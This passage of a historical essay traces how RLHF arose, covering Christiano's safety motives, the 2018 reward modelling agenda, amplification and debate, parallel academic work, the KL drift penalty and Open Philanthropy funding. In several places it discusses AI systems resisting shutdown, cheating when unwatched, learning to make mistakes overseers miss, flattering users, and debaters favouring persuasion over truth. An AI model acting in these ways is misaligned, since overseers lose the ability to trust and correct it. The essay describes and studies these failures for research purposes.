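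In the same interview, Christiano said that a utilitarian concern for future people had led him to AI, because the values of the first powerful AI systems might shape civilisation permanently. In 2021 he told the podcaster Daniel Filan that the risk of misaligned AI made the future perhaps 10% or 20% worse in expectation. These are recollections and later opinions, but they deserve more weight because they agree with what he wrote in 2014 and 2015, when he had much less to gain from saying it.

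### The reward modelling agenda

The 2018 agenda, mostly by researchers at DeepMind, is the clearest statement of what they hoped RLHF would lead to. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, proposed splitting alignment, as RLHF does, into learning what the user wants and learning how to achieve it. The plan rests on two assumptions:

- A machine can learn people's intentions accurately enough.
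- For many tasks, it is easier to judge a result than to produce it.

They supported the first by pointing out that most people understand what others want, and that machines had already learned other fuzzy concepts, such as the difference between a cat and a dog. The second is the principle behind the backflip.

Safety researchers had listed many ways for an agent's incentives to go wrong. The agent might prevent people from switching it off, cause damage unrelated to its task, or cheat when nobody was watching. Leike and colleagues wanted one method, learning a good enough reward model, to deal with all of these. They argued that if any behaviour avoids these problems, some reward function must make that behaviour the best choice. Such a function could give 1 to every acceptable course of events and 0 to everything else. But this only shows that a suitable reward function exists, and a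 machine still has to learn it from people.

People can only teach it what they are able to judge, so the agenda includes a method for harder tasks, called recursive reward modelling. An agent trained on an easier task helps the user judge the next one. Suppose a hospital manager wants an AI system to design all the hospital's software, and she can't tell good software from bad:

1. She trains a first agent to find mistakes in short pieces of code. She can judge its work, because she can run the code and see whether it fails as the agent predicted.
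2. She trains a second agent to write whole programs. They are too long for her to check, so the first agent points out likely mistakes while she compares them. A reward model learns from her assisted choices.
3. She trains a third agent to design the complete system, and the second agent helps her compare the designs, for example by building parts of them to show her how they behave.

The manager still makes the decision at each stage, but mistakes can be passed from one stage to the next. If the first agent always misses one kind of security flaw, the manager will unknowingly reward programs that contain it. The second agent may then learn to write such programs, and will be little help in spotting the flaw when the manager trains the third.

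Leike and colleagues discussed several obstacles themselves:

- Learned models can fail when someone subtly alters an input to fool them, or when a situation is unlike anything in their training.
- Judging isn't always easier than doing. Checking the answer to a yes-or-no question can be as hard as finding it, though they thought asking for an explanation would usually restore the advantage.
- A more capable agent is more likely to surprise its users, although it may also be better at avoiding unsafe situations.
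- An agent with access to the internet can do more kinds of damage than a robot arm.

They left out the question of whose preferences an agent should follow, though they called it obviously important. They also warned that success wasn't guaranteed. The agenda described research that would show whether the approach could work, and they cautioned against reading it as a plan that would achieve alignment if carried out.

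"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" (2018) shared Christiano's aim that safe training should cost no more than the alternatives, so that nobody would have a reason to build unaligned agents. It also argued that any method that stops working as AI improves can only be a stopgap. Ordinary RLHF relies on unaided human judgment, so by its own supporters' standard, it was already a stopgap in 2018, before anyone had used it to make a chatbot.

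### Two ways to give the judge more help

Christiano's preferred way to help the overseer was iterated amplification. A person first oversees the training of an AI system weaker than they are. Once the system becomes useful, the person and several copies of it oversee the next round of training together, and the process repeats with the improved system. The hope is that this team always stays ahead of the system it is training. Christiano told 80,000 Hours that the plan has two parts. Researchers have to be able to train an AI system well when its overseer is smarter than the system, and ensure that a person working with several copies of the system still forms a team that wants what the person wants. RLHF was a way to start on the first part but did nothing for the second, and the human's role would be small by the end of training.

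In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue about the answer to a question and a person picks the winner. Someone who couldn't answer the question might still notice when one side exposes a false step in the other's argument. The challenger in Christiano's earlier approval scheme had a similar job. The debaters learn from human feedback in the form of the judge's decisions, so researchers could hardly test debate until they knew how to train AI systems on human choices. Debate also adds the risk that the debaters will learn to be persuasive instead of correct. It relies on the assumption that defending a lie is harder than exposing one, at least when the opponent is equally capable.

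Both ideas were designed for systems that people can no longer judge without help. No such general system existed in 2018, so neither idea makes much sense as a product plan for that year. This supports the view that Christiano and Amodei wanted RLHF as a foundation for something else.

### Does a safety motive make it safety research?

Even a sincere motive wouldn't guarantee that RLHF makes AI safe. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) reviewed its shortcomings in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Chatbots trained with RLHF had revealed private information, made things up and told users what they wanted to hear. Users could still trick them into breaking their own rules.

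Casper and colleagues separated the problems that better RLHF could fix from those that need another method. The problem of the robot holding its gripper in front of the camera belongs to the first group. OpenAI fixed it by adding thick white lines to the picture so that people could judge depth. This worked because the researchers could supply the information people were missing.

Other mistakes don't go away with more information. In one experiment that Casper and colleagues describe, people with no time limit missed more than half of the critical errors in summaries written by a model. In another, people missed security flaws that an AI coding assistant had introduced. These results complicate the second assumption of the 2018 agenda. Checking a summary may well be easier than writing one, yet still too hard for people to catch the mistakes that matter. When people miss mistakes, RLHF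 rewards a model for making ones they won't notice. It can teach a model to sound confident when it is wrong, because people tend to rate confident answers more highly.

None of this would have surprised the people who developed the method. In the 2018 interview, Christiano worried that AI systems would increasingly optimise the world for things like getting users to press a button saying the AI did well. RLHF trains a system to do something quite close to that. David Krueger, who co-wrote the agenda, also co-wrote the 2023 critique, as did Dragan and Hadfield-Menell, who co-wrote the cooperative game paper. Someone who objects that the safety researchers spread a method they knew was inadequate still accepts their account of what they were trying to do. In his 2023 essay, Christiano defends the work against the charge that it did more harm than good.

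A method can also help with safety when its inventors had other aims. Inverse reinforcement learning is one example, and *Concrete Problems* suggested that hierarchical reinforcement learning, which other researchers had developed for ordinary purposes, might help too. So it makes sense to classify research by what it does. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) does roughly this, and counts RLHF as research on preventing harm from current AI systems, alongside supervised fine-tuning and audits. By that definition, RLHF is safety research even when a company uses it only to please customers. It would still be safety research if Akrour's group had built ChatGPT, so the label doesn't show who invented the method or why.

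The motive is easier to see in what people did after RLHF worked. Companies widely adopted it, but far fewer researchers took up scalable oversight, the harder problem it was supposed to lead to. *Safetywashing* (2024), which examines whether safety benchmarks measure safety, reports that scalable oversight had attracted mainly effective altruist researchers at Google DeepMind and Anthropic, with little interest from the rest of the field. Ten years after Christiano first suggested that Hugh would need help from other agents, *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models* (2024) still listed key problems in scalable oversight as unsolved, including how people and AI models should work together to give feedback.

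## The move to language models and who else was close

A safety motive explains why some people at OpenAI and DeepMind wanted RLHF, but other people could have built it for other reasons. Several groups were training machines on human feedback at about the same time, and a few worked with text. The closer their methods were to RLHF, the more likely it is that RLHF would have appeared without OpenAI.

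### Robots and a bowling game

In January 2017, five months before the 2017 paper, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues introduced a method called COACH in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*. They taught a small wheeled robot five behaviours, such as following a pink ball or backing away from it. The robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds while one of the researchers used a Nintendo Wii controller to send it feedback of +1, +4 or −1. Each behaviour took less than two minutes to teach, including checking that it worked.

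COACH came out of an experiment on how people give feedback. Online participants watched a virtual dog walk across a grid and rated its steps from −50 to 50. The dog's last walk always began with the same mediocre step, but its earlier walks were bad, mediocre or good. People gave that step about +10 on average if the dog had been bad before, −18 if it had been mediocre and −11 if it had been good. They apparently based their ratings on whether the dog had improved.

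COACH therefore treats feedback as a measure of improvement, which reinforcement learning researchers call the advantage:

advantage of an action = value of that action − value of the agent's usual behaviour

Suppose turning towards the ball is worth 6 in the long run and the robot's usual behaviour is worth 4. Turning has an advantage of 2, so the trainer should praise it. Once the robot always turns, its usual behaviour is also worth 6, so the advantage is 0 and the trainer can stop praising it. The feedback adjusts the policy directly, without a reward model.

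This is a problem for any system that learns to predict ratings, and MacGlashan and colleagues showed why with a robot trained using TAMER. They taught it to stay still near the ball by giving it many rewards in quick succession, and to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed still. They rewarded it once for that, and it drove off. One reward was much less than the burst it had learned to predict, so its prediction for staying still fell below its prediction for moving. Comparisons avoid much of this trouble because they don't need a steady scale, as Christiano had pointed out in *Efficient feedback*.

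COACH did not use a deep network. The researchers built the robot's visual features by hand and left learning them for later.

The second group, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, had people compare two trajectories of a simulated car and learned a reward function from the answers. They presented this work, *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, at a robotics conference in July 2017, a month after the 2017 paper came out. Conference review takes months, so they almost certainly developed their method without having read that paper.

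Their program generated its own questions instead of choosing among clips the car had already produced. It searched for a pair of trajectories where either answer would rule out many of the remaining guesses about what the person wanted. Suppose 100 guesses remained, and one question would eliminate 50 whichever way the person answered, while another would eliminate 90 or 10 depending on the answer. The program would pick the first, because it scored each question by how many guesses the less informative answer would eliminate.

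Designing questions this way is slow. In a 2018 follow-up at Stanford, *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Bıyık and Sadigh generated ten questions at a time so that people didn't have to wait after every answer. They were improving the older academic approach of asking a few very good questions. Their reward was still a weighted sum of features the researchers had picked in advance, and they remarked that deep reinforcement learning can increase the number of questions needed. Picking features works for driving, where someone can list things like speed and distance from other cars. It's harder to see how it would have led to a program that writes good summaries, since nobody has a satisfactory list of what makes a summary good.

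The third group did use a deep network. In September 2017, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, updated TAMER to learn from the screen of the Atari game Bowling. Peter Stone, who had created TAMER with Knox, was one of the four authors. Their system worked like this:

1. Before any training by people, a network learned to compress two screen images, or 51,200 numbers, into 100 numbers.
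2. A trainer watched the agent play and signalled approval or disapproval.
3. The system credited each signal to what the agent had done between 0.2 and 4 seconds earlier.
4. A second, smaller network learned to predict the signal for each of the four possible actions, and the agent took the action with the highest prediction.
5. The system stored the feedback and kept learning from it, so that each signal counted many times.

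Nine people each trained an agent for 15 minutes, typically giving about 1,000 signals. Six of the agents beat their trainers' own scores at the game, and the other three matched them. The original TAMER, with its weighted sum, learned nothing useful from the same screen. Knox and Stone had suspected in 2008 that the weighted sum was limiting TAMER, and they were right at least on this game.

Warnell and colleagues criticised the 2017 paper's method for needing a simulator running in the background and about 10 million steps of practice. They wrote that their own method ran on an ordinary laptop and needed a few thousand steps. Since their design follows TAMER so closely, they would probably have built it even if Christiano and colleagues had published nothing. But Bowling suits live feedback unusually well. The player has few choices, and a few seconds after each throw the trainer can see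 how many pins fell. Like the original TAMER, their agent also optimised only for immediate feedback.

Each group was missing a different part of RLHF. COACH had no reward model, Sadigh and colleagues had no deep network, and Deep TAMER had no comparisons and no long-term planning. All these parts had been published, and the researchers were reading one another's papers. There's a strong case that somebody would have combined them for games and robots within a few years.

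### Human feedback on text

Isbell's 2001 agent, one of the earliest to learn from human rewards, took part in a text-based online chat room and learned from the feedback of several users. According to MacGlashan and colleagues, the researchers had trouble because people gave less feedback over time.

Most later research on language used formulas as rewards. For translation, the usual formula was BLEU, which counts how many short word sequences a translation shares with one that a person wrote. ROUGE does a similar job for summaries. Both take very little computation, but a good translation that uses different words gets a poor score.

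Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, the first OpenAI paper on RLHF for language models, listed other researchers who had moved towards human judgement:

- In 2017, Khanh Nguyen and colleagues trained a translation system by reinforcement learning on BLEU scores that they had distorted to imitate the errors of human raters. No people gave feedback.
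- In 2018, Julia Kreutzer and colleagues used real human evaluations of translations. They learned a reward from them and trained on it, using translations the system had already produced.
- In 2019, Natasha Jaques and colleagues trained a chatbot on implicit preferences, meaning signals in people's behaviour that they hadn't intended as ratings.
- Also in 2019, Sanghyun Yi and colleagues learned rewards from people to improve a chatbot, but converted them into a form that allowed supervised training.

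The work by Kreutzer and colleagues is the strongest evidence against any claim that OpenAI was alone. They trained a policy on a reward learned from human judgements of text, a year before OpenAI published the same combination. They did not have a large language model with general knowledge of writing, which OpenAI had by 2019.

Work on summarisation was an even closer parallel. In September 2019, the same month as OpenAI's paper, Florian Böhm and colleagues published a system that learned a reward from human evaluations of summaries and used it to train a summariser by reinforcement learning. Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI called this concurrent work. They wrote that Böhm's group had studied the learned reward and policy in more detail on one set of news articles, while their own work covered more tasks, collected more data and used larger models.

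Two teams published the same idea in the same month, so neither can have been essential to it. Both could draw on the 2017 paper, so the timing shows only that the step from games to text was likely once that paper existed. Kreutzer's and Böhm's groups still matter for the continuity account because they came to human feedback from research on translation and summarisation, where people had been unhappy with the BLEU and ROUGE metrics for years.

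### From a failed prototype to a product

OpenAI had meant to get to language sooner. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano recalls that when he joined full-time in 2017, he considered running the first project on artificial feedback from a program. Dario Amodei, his manager, persuaded him that human feedback would be more convincing. In mid-2017, Alec Radford, who later led the work on the language model GPT-2, helped him build a language prototype. It used an LSTM, an older kind of neural network, because transformers, which nearly all later language models use, weren't yet available. The results didn't look promising enough to scale up.

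Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI at about the same time. He wanted to start with RLHF and then move on to debate. He and Christiano both thought language models were the most important area to study, but Christiano recalls that Irving was more convinced than he was. In 2018 he started a larger team, which finished its first project in 2019. Much of the work was building software that could handle large language models, which was hard because others at OpenAI were developing GPT-2 at the same time. Christiano had hoped to have a language version in the first half of 2018, and he now says his schedule was about 2.5 times too optimistic.

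Irving later left for DeepMind, and Christiano took over the team. Its next paper, by Stiennon and colleagues in 2020, improved the summaries enough that the method seemed ready for products. Some of the team then began applying it to OpenAI's commercial models. Ryan Lowe eventually led that effort, which became a separate team and produced InstructGPT. Christiano left at the start of 2021, and Jan Leike took over the original team.

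This account comes from one participant, who wrote it while defending the work. But his dates are consistent with the published papers, and he has little to gain from admitting to a failed prototype and a missed schedule. The prototype failed in 2017 even though the people who most wanted RLHF for language had the idea, the money and an expert in language models, so they probably needed a better language model more than a better way to learn from people.

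### The objective and its drift penalty

The 2019 method starts with a language model that has already learned to write. People see the beginning of a text and four possible continuations, and pick the best. Offering four choices saves time, because a person has to read the beginning only once. A reward model then learns to give each continuation a score, using the same kind of formula as the 2017 paper:

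P(person picks continuation 1) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂) + exp(r₃) + exp(r₄))

If the scores are 2, 1, 0 and 0, the first continuation has a probability of 7.39 / 12.11, or about 0.61.

Simply training the language model to get high scores would be a mistake. The reward model has seen only ordinary writing, so it may give a very high score to nonsense that nobody has ever shown it. Ziegler and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the original model:

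R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β × log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x))

Here x is the beginning of the text and y is the continuation. The reward model's score is r, π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training writes y, and ρ(y|x) is the probability that the original model writes it. The number β sets the size of the penalty for drifting from the original model. The average of the logarithm over everything the model in training writes is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another.

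Suppose the task is to continue a story cheerfully, and β is 0.2. With invented numbers, two continuations might compare like this:

| Continuation | Score | Original probability | New probability | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sensible, cheerful sentence | 2 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 0.92 | 1.08 |
| The word "wonderful" over and over | 4 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 10 | 4.14 | −0.14 |

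The reward model prefers the nonsense, but the original model would almost never have written it, so the penalty more than cancels its advantage.

The best possible policy under this objective also has an exact formula, which multiplies the original probability of each continuation by exp(score / β), then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the original model writes A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time, and the reward model scores A at 0 and B at 1. With β at 10, the best policy writes B about 11% of the time, so training has hardly changed anything. With β at 0.5 it writes B 45% of the time, and with β at 0.1 nearly always. A continuation that the original model would never write keeps a probability of zero whatever the value of β.

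Ziegler and colleagues gave three reasons for the penalty. It keeps the model's writing varied, close to the kind of text the reward model scores reliably, and coherent and on topic, which mattered because they had asked people to judge only style. The second reason concerns the problem that caused the endless Pong rallies of 2017. The remedy then was to keep collecting feedback. The penalty was another remedy, and it required no extra human time.

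Ziegler and colleagues credited the idea to Jaques and colleagues, researchers outside OpenAI who had used it in their 2019 chatbot. Some of them had first used it in a 2017 system that composed music with rewards based on music theory, to stop it from writing strange tunes. The idea was a standard part of the method that trained ChatGPT.

The other parts came from several places:

| Part of the 2019 method | Source |
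|---|---|
| Reward model trained on human choices | The 2017 paper, following Akrour's and Wilson's groups |
| Four choices instead of two | Ziegler and colleagues |
| Language model that already writes well | GPT-2, from Radford and others at OpenAI |
| Reward model that starts as a copy of the language model | Earlier work by Radford and others |
| Drift penalty | Jaques and colleagues |
| PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm | John Schulman and others at OpenAI |

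### Good style and copied summaries

The results were uneven. For style, 5,000 human choices were enough, and using 20,000 brought no improvement. People preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's 86% of the time, and to those of a model trained on an automatic measure of positive sentiment 77% of the time. The second preference suggests that human judgements added something the automatic measure missed.

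The summarization models were trained on 60,000 human choices and mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the article. The human labellers liked these summaries better than ones written by people, but no better than the article's first three sentences. The models learned to copy because the labellers rewarded it, and Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labellers were using copying as a quick sign of accuracy, since copied sentences are rarely wrong.

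People also disagreed a lot when choosing among four texts, where random choices would agree 25% of the time. The researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time, but with the paid labellers only 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on one of the summary tasks. A reward model trained on the labellers' choices could predict them well and still miss what the researchers wanted.

Stiennon and colleagues tackled this in 2020 by working much more closely with their labellers and using simple pairs of summaries. This time people preferred the trained model's summaries to human-written ones, and to those of larger models trained only with supervised fine-tuning. They also confirmed why the drift penalty matters. When they let the model drift too far, the reward model's scores kept improving while people liked the summaries less and less.

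OpenAI probably pulled clearly ahead of the academic groups with its 2020 paper. Its advantage was mostly in expensive or tedious things, such as larger models, more comparisons and better supervision of the people making those comparisons. None of these was a new idea, but a university group working on summaries would have struggled to afford them.

### What Schulman remembered

Kara Manke of UC Berkeley asked Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who led the team behind ChatGPT, how he got the idea of using RLHF for it. He said "there had been papers about this for a while", but that the first version resembling OpenAI's current practice was the 2017 paper. He credited that paper to OpenAI's safety team, which wanted models to listen to people and try to do what they want. He joined in after the team had moved on to summaries, around when GPT-3 finished training, because he "saw the potential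 in that whole research direction".

As a co-founder, he had reason to favour an OpenAI paper, but he didn't co-write it, and he brought up the earlier work himself. He also distinguishes the first paper on the idea from the first version that an engineer in 2023 would recognise, which people tend to confuse. He sides with the continuity account on the first and with OpenAI on the second.

### Would another laboratory have done it?

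A commenter on Christiano's essay argued that RLHF was far from inevitable. The commenter wrote that since GPT-3, Anthropic was the only laboratory focused on AI capabilities, other than OpenAI, to have set up its own RLHF system, and that Anthropic didn't count because so many of its staff had come from OpenAI. The comment put the time between GPT-3 and ChatGPT at a year and a half, but it was about two and a half years, which strengthens the argument.

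Taken literally, the claim is wrong. In March 2022 DeepMind described GopherCite, a language model that supports its answers with quotations, and in September it described Sparrow, a chatbot. It trained both by reinforcement learning on human preferences. But DeepMind researchers had co-written the 2017 paper, and Irving, who had led OpenAI's first language project, worked on both systems. It does seem true that before ChatGPT, no laboratory without close ties to the 2017 authors had published a comparable system for a large, general language model.

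Google came fairly close with LaMDA, a chatbot it described in early 2022. LaMDA was trained to predict people's ratings of possible replies, and it used these predictions to discard bad replies and rank the rest. This is similar to using a reward model without reinforcement learning. Some companies may also have run experiments they didn't publish.

The narrower claim proves less than it appears to, because OpenAI had already published its method and released code for it in 2019. A laboratory that used RLHF in 2021 would have been copying it, not inventing it independently. A fair test of independent invention covers the years before September 2019, and Kreutzer's and Böhm's groups count in that period, even though their models were small.

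The commenter's evidence does show that other companies were slow to adopt a method they could read about. Perhaps they didn't see its value, in which case ChatGPT might have come much later without OpenAI's safety team. Or perhaps they saw no hurry because language models weren't yet good enough to sell to the public, and would have turned to RLHF once the models improved. Christiano takes the second view. He replied that his team worked on RLHF before it mattered commercially, and that without them the work "would have got done later". But he also writes in his essay that before 2017 most machine learning researchers he talked to considered training on expensive human judgements impractical. If so, somebody had to change their minds, and the 2017 paper probably helped.

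Much of the argument was about Schulman. Christiano thought Schulman would have done RLHF or something just as good, because he specialised in reinforcement learning and had moved to language models after GPT-3's success. The commenter objected that Schulman also cared about safety, so he was a poor example of what an ordinary engineer would have done. Schulman's interviews partly support both views. He told Patel, in *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, that GPT-3 led him to change his own and his team's direction, which fits Christiano's view. But he told Manke that he then joined work the safety team had already shown to be promising. The interviews don't establish how long he would have taken to start that work himself.

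He might also have found another way. Schulman told Patel that someone with access to GPT-3.5, the model underneath ChatGPT, could have made something "decently close" to it without reinforcement learning. It would have taken several rounds of supervised fine-tuning, with people correcting the model's answers each time, and he didn't think it would have been easy. Christiano likewise thought that if companies had never adopted RLHF, it would most likely have been because cruder methods worked just as well.

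That makes it fairly likely that someone would have built a good chatbot without the 2017 authors, and somewhat less likely that they would have used RLHF. The parallel work gives little idea of how much later the chatbot would have arrived. Böhm's group published in the same month as OpenAI, but its system summarised news articles, and OpenAI took three more years to get from that stage to ChatGPT.

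## Funding, careers and citations as evidence

Schulman credited the 2017 paper to OpenAI's safety team, but people disagree about what AI safety is. Some regard it as a field in its own right and count RLHF among its discoveries. Others regard it as a branch of machine learning, or as a project that effective altruists funded and staffed. The obvious evidence is who the researchers were, who paid them and whom later researchers cite.

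### Who the six authors were

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) had six authors. Leike, Martic and Legg worked at DeepMind, so Google was paying half the team. Christiano, Brown and Amodei did their work on the paper at OpenAI, which was then a nonprofit.

The authors' training doesn't connect them to preference-based reinforcement learning. Christiano came from theoretical computer science and Amodei from biophysics. Leike describes his subject on his personal web page as reinforcement learning theory. He studied it at the Australian National University under Marcus Hutter, who is known for a mathematical theory of ideally intelligent agents. Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had also been Hutter's student. Nobody from Akrour's or Wilson's group was on the team. If the method passed from universities to companies, it did so through published papers rather than people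 changing jobs.

Leike also writes that he "prototyped" RLHF at DeepMind, adding another verb to "pioneered" and "invented". He wrote this after the method had become famous.

The OpenAI authors had the clearer ties to effective altruism. In early 2017 Christiano and Amodei were both technical advisers to Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), a grantmaker closely associated with the movement. At the time, Open Philanthropy published the personal relationships behind its grants, and a GitHub user, riceissa (2017), tallied them. Christiano was named for three grants, which went to OpenAI, the research institute Yudkowsky had co-founded, and a summer programme for talented teenagers. Amodei was named for grants to OpenAI and to a neurobiology group at MIT. The MIT grant has more to do with his training than with AI risk.

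### The grant to OpenAI

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy (2017) announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI, paid over three years. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other member, oversee its safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy also disclosed that Amodei and Christiano lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

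Open Philanthropy deserves some credit for publishing this, but its reasoning for the grant relied largely on advice that wasn't independent. It wanted to work closely with an organisation that was explicitly trying to build transformative AI, was advancing the state of the art and employed top researchers. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted best. That judgement was probably correct, but it came largely from Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, two of whom worked at OpenAI.

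It's much harder to credit the grant with RLHF. The 2017 paper came out only three months later, so most of the work must have been under way or finished by then. OpenAI had first asked about money for safety research, but Open Philanthropy offered general support, which OpenAI could spend on anything. Open Philanthropy noted that most of OpenAI's work was ordinary research on advancing AI, and didn't mention learning from human feedback. It expected more benefit from the partnership than from the money. The experiments were also cheap. By the 2017 paper's estimates, an Atari agent cost about $61 in computing and labour, so the main expense was almost certainly salaries, and OpenAI had other donors.

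The money could have mattered more for the move to language models, because the three years of funding ran until early 2020, covering the 2019 paper and much of the work on summaries. But the money was general support, which nobody can trace to a particular project.

People have argued more about whether OpenAI itself depended on the grant. In the forum discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat?*, a commenter who had gone back through messages from 2016 and talked to Karnofsky saw almost no chance that OpenAI would have failed to start without it. This must be literally true, since OpenAI started in 2015, before the grant. The commenter thought that without the grant OpenAI would most likely have had to raise money and set up its for-profit company sooner. Another commenter asked the better question of whether OpenAI would have achieved enough to attract Microsoft's $1 billion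 before its own money ran out, but neither of them could answer it.

In *Stephen Fowler's Shortform*, Fowler considers the grant a terrible decision. He argues that people should have expected OpenAI's later direction because companies rarely turn down huge profits and power. He wants outsiders to re-examine other major decisions by those responsible, and names Karnofsky and Christiano as closely involved. Open Philanthropy's disclosure supports the claim about Karnofsky. It also establishes a conflict of interest involving Christiano, but doesn't include what he advised.

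### The grant to Russell's centre

In August 2016, Open Philanthropy recommended $5,555,550 over five years to launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, led by Russell. The center's other researchers included Abbeel and Dragan, two of his co-authors on the cooperative game paper. Conn (2016) announced in *New Center for Human-Compatible AI* that Open Philanthropy would be the main funder. Open Philanthropy had made a smaller AI grant in 2015.

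Russell already had some money. According to Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI*, he had about:

- $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute
- $280,000 from DARPA, the US military's research agency
- $1.5 million from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity, spread over ten years

He had committed most of it, or soon would. Open Philanthropy understood that he wouldn't announce a new centre without substantial extra funding, and it knew of nobody else likely to provide that soon. He had also applied to the National Science Foundation for $7 million to $10 million, but the decision was months away and competition was strong. The centre therefore probably wouldn't have been founded in 2016 without a funder close to effective altruism.

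Russell's ideas predated the grant. He had proposed inverse reinforcement learning in 1998, and the cooperative game paper was already public when the grant arrived. His funding history is still unclear, because riceissa's tally includes $1,186,000 that Open Philanthropy gave the Future of Life Institute in 2015 for reducing AI risk, and some of it may have reached him.

Open Philanthropy, a funder close to effective altruism, made the grant because it wanted more people to take up AI safety as a career and hoped that a well-funded centre at a major university would secure the subject's place within machine learning and AI. It gave a 50% chance that within two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and at least one of Open Philanthropy's advisers would consider its reputation reasonably good. Open Philanthropy later renewed the grant, with $11,955,246 over five more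 years.

The announcement of the Berkeley grant lists no personal relationships. This alone means little, because under its *Relationship Disclosure Policy* Open Philanthropy stopped publishing most disclosures in August 2017 and removed most of the old ones, partly for privacy. But a second tally by riceissa, dated 12 August 2017, still has disclosures for about two dozen other grants and none for Berkeley. The evidence is weak because it comes from one person's database, but it suggests there was nothing at Berkeley like the shared house.

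### "Developed RLHF"

In 2023 Scott Alexander published a list of effective altruism's achievements. The first item under AI was that effective altruists had "developed RLHF", which he said was widely considered the key breakthrough behind ChatGPT. He counted an achievement if effective altruists had either funded it or done the work. He admitted to slightly conflating the movement with people who worry about AI and with rationalism, a related movement devoted to clear thinking.

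He has a reasonable case by that rule. Christiano led the research on the 2017 paper, and he and Amodei were advising the movement's best-known grantmaker when they did the work. "Developed" is also a weaker claim than "invented". But Google employed half the authors, so it could claim RLHF by the same rule. So could the academics whose algorithm the 2017 paper followed, if "the work" includes designing the method. Since all three parties could claim the whole achievement, the rule doesn't help divide the credit among them.

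Some readers objected that the list left out what would have happened without effective altruism. One pointed out that many of the same people would still have done useful things. Another agreed that this was a good point but thought it applied relatively little to AI safety, because the movement's contribution there was so distinctive. That contribution may have been distinctive in AI safety as a whole, but RLHF is a poor example, because Kreutzer's group was training on human judgements of text by 2018 and Böhm's by 2019.

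The angrier objection was that RLHF shouldn't be on a list of good deeds. One commenter noted that it was controversial even among AI safety researchers. Another asked whether a discovery that powered ChatGPT had increased or reduced the danger, and compared the effective altruists to heroes of Greek tragedy who bring about the fate they are trying to escape. Someone replied that Alexander was only showing how much influence the movement had had, good or bad. But Alexander put RLHF on the same list as the malaria nets, and people usually defend a movement by listing the good it has done.

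A critic can't consistently make both objections, that effective altruists contributed almost nothing to RLHF and that their contribution was a disaster. If RLHF would have arrived at about the same time anyway, the movement deserves little credit or blame for it.

### What researchers count as AI safety

RLHF is now near the centre of what researchers call alignment. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) studied the philosophical assumptions in 94 influential papers. It started its search from four "seed" papers that it treated as canonical, each with more than 1,000 citations: the 2017 paper, Askell's 2021 paper, the InstructGPT paper and a 2022 paper from Anthropic on training a helpful and harmless assistant. All four are about learning from human preferences, and all four came from AI companies rather than the academic groups that worked on preferences before 2017.

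Citations are good evidence of reputation but poor evidence of origins, partly because researchers mostly cite recent work. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) measured the age of the papers that researchers cite. In 2025, papers on reward models cited work that was 3.6 years old on average, compared with 5.0 years for papers on evaluation metrics, the formulas used to score a model's output. About 62% of the citations in reward model papers were to work less than two years old. Akrour's first preference paper was 14 years old by then. Papers in a fast-growing subject cite recent work because most of the available papers are new, so this pattern doesn't show that researchers deliberately ignored Akrour. But a student who follows the references back from a current paper will probably stop at OpenAI's work.

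For *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research for papers that combined terms for AI with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They also followed references from 11 influential papers, which brought the total to 2,783, and kept 383 after reading. The largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data, while the smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour and included the few papers directly about existential risk. They concluded that AI safety is a natural extension of older safety engineering, such as the work that keeps aircraft reliable, and that people are wrong to treat it as mainly about existential risk.

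Their method helped to produce that result, because searching for "robust" finds many papers about robustness. They stopped collecting in November 2023 and, as they acknowledge, left out most preprints and the online forums where some safety researchers develop many of their ideas. Christiano's posts on approval-directed agents are the kind of writing this excludes. A review of peer-reviewed papers can establish that much safety work has nothing to do with existential risk, but it can't show where the ideas behind RLHF came from.

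The review is more useful as evidence that a paper can come to count as safety research years after publication, when somebody finds a safety use for it. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh excluded papers that did not clearly state a need for safe AI as a motive. Yet their 11 starting papers included Ng and Russell's from 2000, which gave two reasons for inverse reinforcement learning, neither of them safety. They also picked InstructGPT and a paper on imitation through inverse reinforcement learning as representative work on keeping AI under control. They themselves noticed that earlier research on training agents mostly addressed technical problems in reinforcement learning, and that later research took up the aim of matching machines' goals to people's.

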